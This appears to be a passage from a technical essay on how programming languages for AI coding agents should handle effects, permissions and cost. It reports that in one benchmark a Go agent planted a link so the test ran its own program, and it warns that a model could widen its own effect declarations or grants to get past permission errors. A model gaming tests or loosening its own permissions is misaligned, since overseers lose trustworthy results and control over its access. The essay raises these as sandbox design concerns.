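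Models are at a disadvantage when they write in a new isolated language, because they have seen little or no code in it. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) tested models in Java and three functional languages, Scala (used by TACIT), Haskell (used by ELBA) and OCaml. GPT-3.5 solved 22.2% of the problems in Java, 19.3% in Scala, 14.5% in Haskell and 9.4% in OCaml. GPT-5 solved about three times as many overall, but models' code in the functional languages still often failed to compile, probably for lack of training examples.

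Newer agents can often reach the right answer anyway and pay for it in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming problems in four languages, with all the tests available. Accuracy barely depended on the language, except that one model did much worse in OCaml. The table shows the tokens that three of the models wrote, compared with Python on the same problems:

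| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 times | 1.07 times | 1.44 times |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.21 times | 1.20 times | 1.69 times |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.34 times | 1.57 times | 1.54 times |

All five models used more tokens for OCaml than for Python, between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many. Some of the extra tokens went into programs that didn't compile, and some agents wrote a solution in Python first and then translated it. A lack of training data can't fully explain differences between languages, because one large public collection of code holds about as much Java as Python, and two of the three models still used more tokens for Java.

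Some of this extra cost may come from types themselves. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that Yusuke Endoh, a Ruby developer, had Claude Code build a simplified version of Git 600 times. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the cheapest, and languages with static types took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost correspondingly more. In DEV Community's *Which Programming Language Is Best for AI Coding Agents*, Endoh limits the conclusion to small prototypes.

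The programmer Dan Luu found faults in that benchmark. One test looked for the finished program in the wrong folder, so Rust failed it. A Go agent then put a link to its own program in that folder, and the test ran the Go program whatever language it was supposed to check. Rust passed every test once Luu scored it properly. The error affects the claim that Rust is hard for models more than it affects the cost figures.

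Luu also ran two larger tests, a decoder for compressed files and a copy of the document converter Pandoc. With GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, dynamic languages did better than static ones on the decoder. At the highest effort, the results were mixed, and two static languages did best. Neither group did clearly better on the converter. Obscure languages tended to do worse on both tests, although Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from two tasks. Together, the tests suggest that unfamiliarity is a bigger concern for a new language than static typing.

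*APEX-SWE* (2026) offers an argument for permissive languages. Agents solved 27.3% of its Python tasks and 10.0% of its Java tasks, which the paper attributes partly to the fact that Python runs imperfect code. The agent can see the failure and correct the code. This is weak evidence about types, because the Java tasks also involved a difficult web framework, and Go, which checks types strictly, came second with 20.4%. Running imperfect code is also dangerous if a half-finished attempt can delete files. An interpreter that starts with no access, or a dry-run handler, lets the agent learn from a failed run without that risk.

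### What effect information gives back

A compiler can use effect information to make programs faster. Suppose an ETAS program builds the same prompt every time it retries a model call. If building the prompt has no effects and its inputs haven't changed, the compiler can move that work out of the loop so that the program does it only once.

Tan and colleagues tested such changes on 26 programs, running each 21 times at every optimisation level. At the highest level, execution time fell by 23.2% on average, and by between 8.9% and 42.2% for individual programs. The tests used scripted answers instead of models, so these times exclude any wait for a model. In a program that spends 95% of its time waiting for a model, the same improvement would cut total time by about 1%.

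The test programs also favoured the compiler because they offered more opportunities for optimisation than real code does. Tan and colleagues surveyed 17 open-source agent projects and found about one opportunity per 1,060 lines. They then wrote test programs of about 270 lines each, combining six of the patterns they had found. The test programs therefore had at least one opportunity per 45 lines, more than 20 times the density in the real projects.

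Their compiler can also shorten prompts. They tested this on 12 synthetic workflows with a real model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, running each workflow once per setting:

| What the compiler leaves out | Reduction in input tokens |
|---|---|
| parts of the earlier conversation | 12.3% |
| tools the workflow doesn't need | 16.7% |
| fields of tool results that the program doesn't use | 31.4% |
| source code unrelated to the task | 7.1% |
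| all four | 67.8% |

With all four settings on, all 12 workflows gave the right result. Five of the 72 runs failed under other settings, three because of an extra model call and two because of wrong fields in a report. A saving of two-thirds would easily offset the extra tokens that an unfamiliar language requires, if it carried over to real programs. But most of the saving comes from declaring tools and their result types in the language, so a typed language without effect rows could achieve much of it.

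Quasar's gain is more likely to matter in practice, because starting independent calls together reduces the time spent waiting for them. In tests with recorded calls, this cut running time by 18% on GQA and 27% on AgentDojo. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the reduction was 93%.

### Defaults for a small scripting language

A scripting language should run a ten-line program without much preparation, and models will write a growing share of those programs. Its designers can choose among three defaults:

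| Default | What the contracts script must contain | If the author forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| strict: every function declares its effects, as in Vera | four annotations, and another for each function that calls `load`, `summarise` or `save` | the compiler rejects the script |
| inferred effects, as in Koka | the limit on line 10 | depends on what a missing limit means |
| permissive, with optional checks, as in ilo | nothing | the script runs with full access |

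Strict declarations help reviewers and take a model only a few tokens each to write. Leaving one out produces the kind of error that models repair well. But a model can repair it just by adding `write` to the declaration, so a strict language still needs permissions granted at launch, like those in Edmondson's AILANG.

New syntax is probably the larger burden. Neward's profile of AILANG lists several instruction files for coding agents. These files have to make up for missing training data, and they take up room in the prompt. Inferred effects avoid much of this, because ordinary functions can look the way they do in Python. But a change deep inside a library can then widen the effects of all the code that depends on it without changing any signature. A language can limit this problem by requiring packages to declare the effects of their public functions.

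Permissive defaults make a language easy to adopt, but they leave line 10 with everything the user can do unless somebody remembers the check.

Designers can decide separately whether code must declare its effects and whether it starts with access. Monty requires no effect annotations, yet its code starts with no access, and startup takes about 5 milliseconds. For a small scripting language, a familiar syntax, inferred effects and no access until someone grants it is probably the best combination. If line 10 sets no limit, the model's code should then be allowed no effects. The contracts script would need three grants at launch and one limit in its text, while a scratch script that only computes would need neither.

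Tracked capabilities are worth the eight annotations they require when a script handles secrets or passes permissions between agents. A library author can write most of those annotations once. Rules on where data may flow require extra typing and can also block legitimate tasks, as ELBA's policies did, so a scripting language should let programmers turn them on for the data that needs them.

Many first runs will fail because programs start without access. The error should name the missing grant, for example "line 6 needs write access to `out`". A model can use that message to choose another approach, but it must not be able to edit the grants. Otherwise, it will add `out` to the list as readily as it adds `write` to an effect row.
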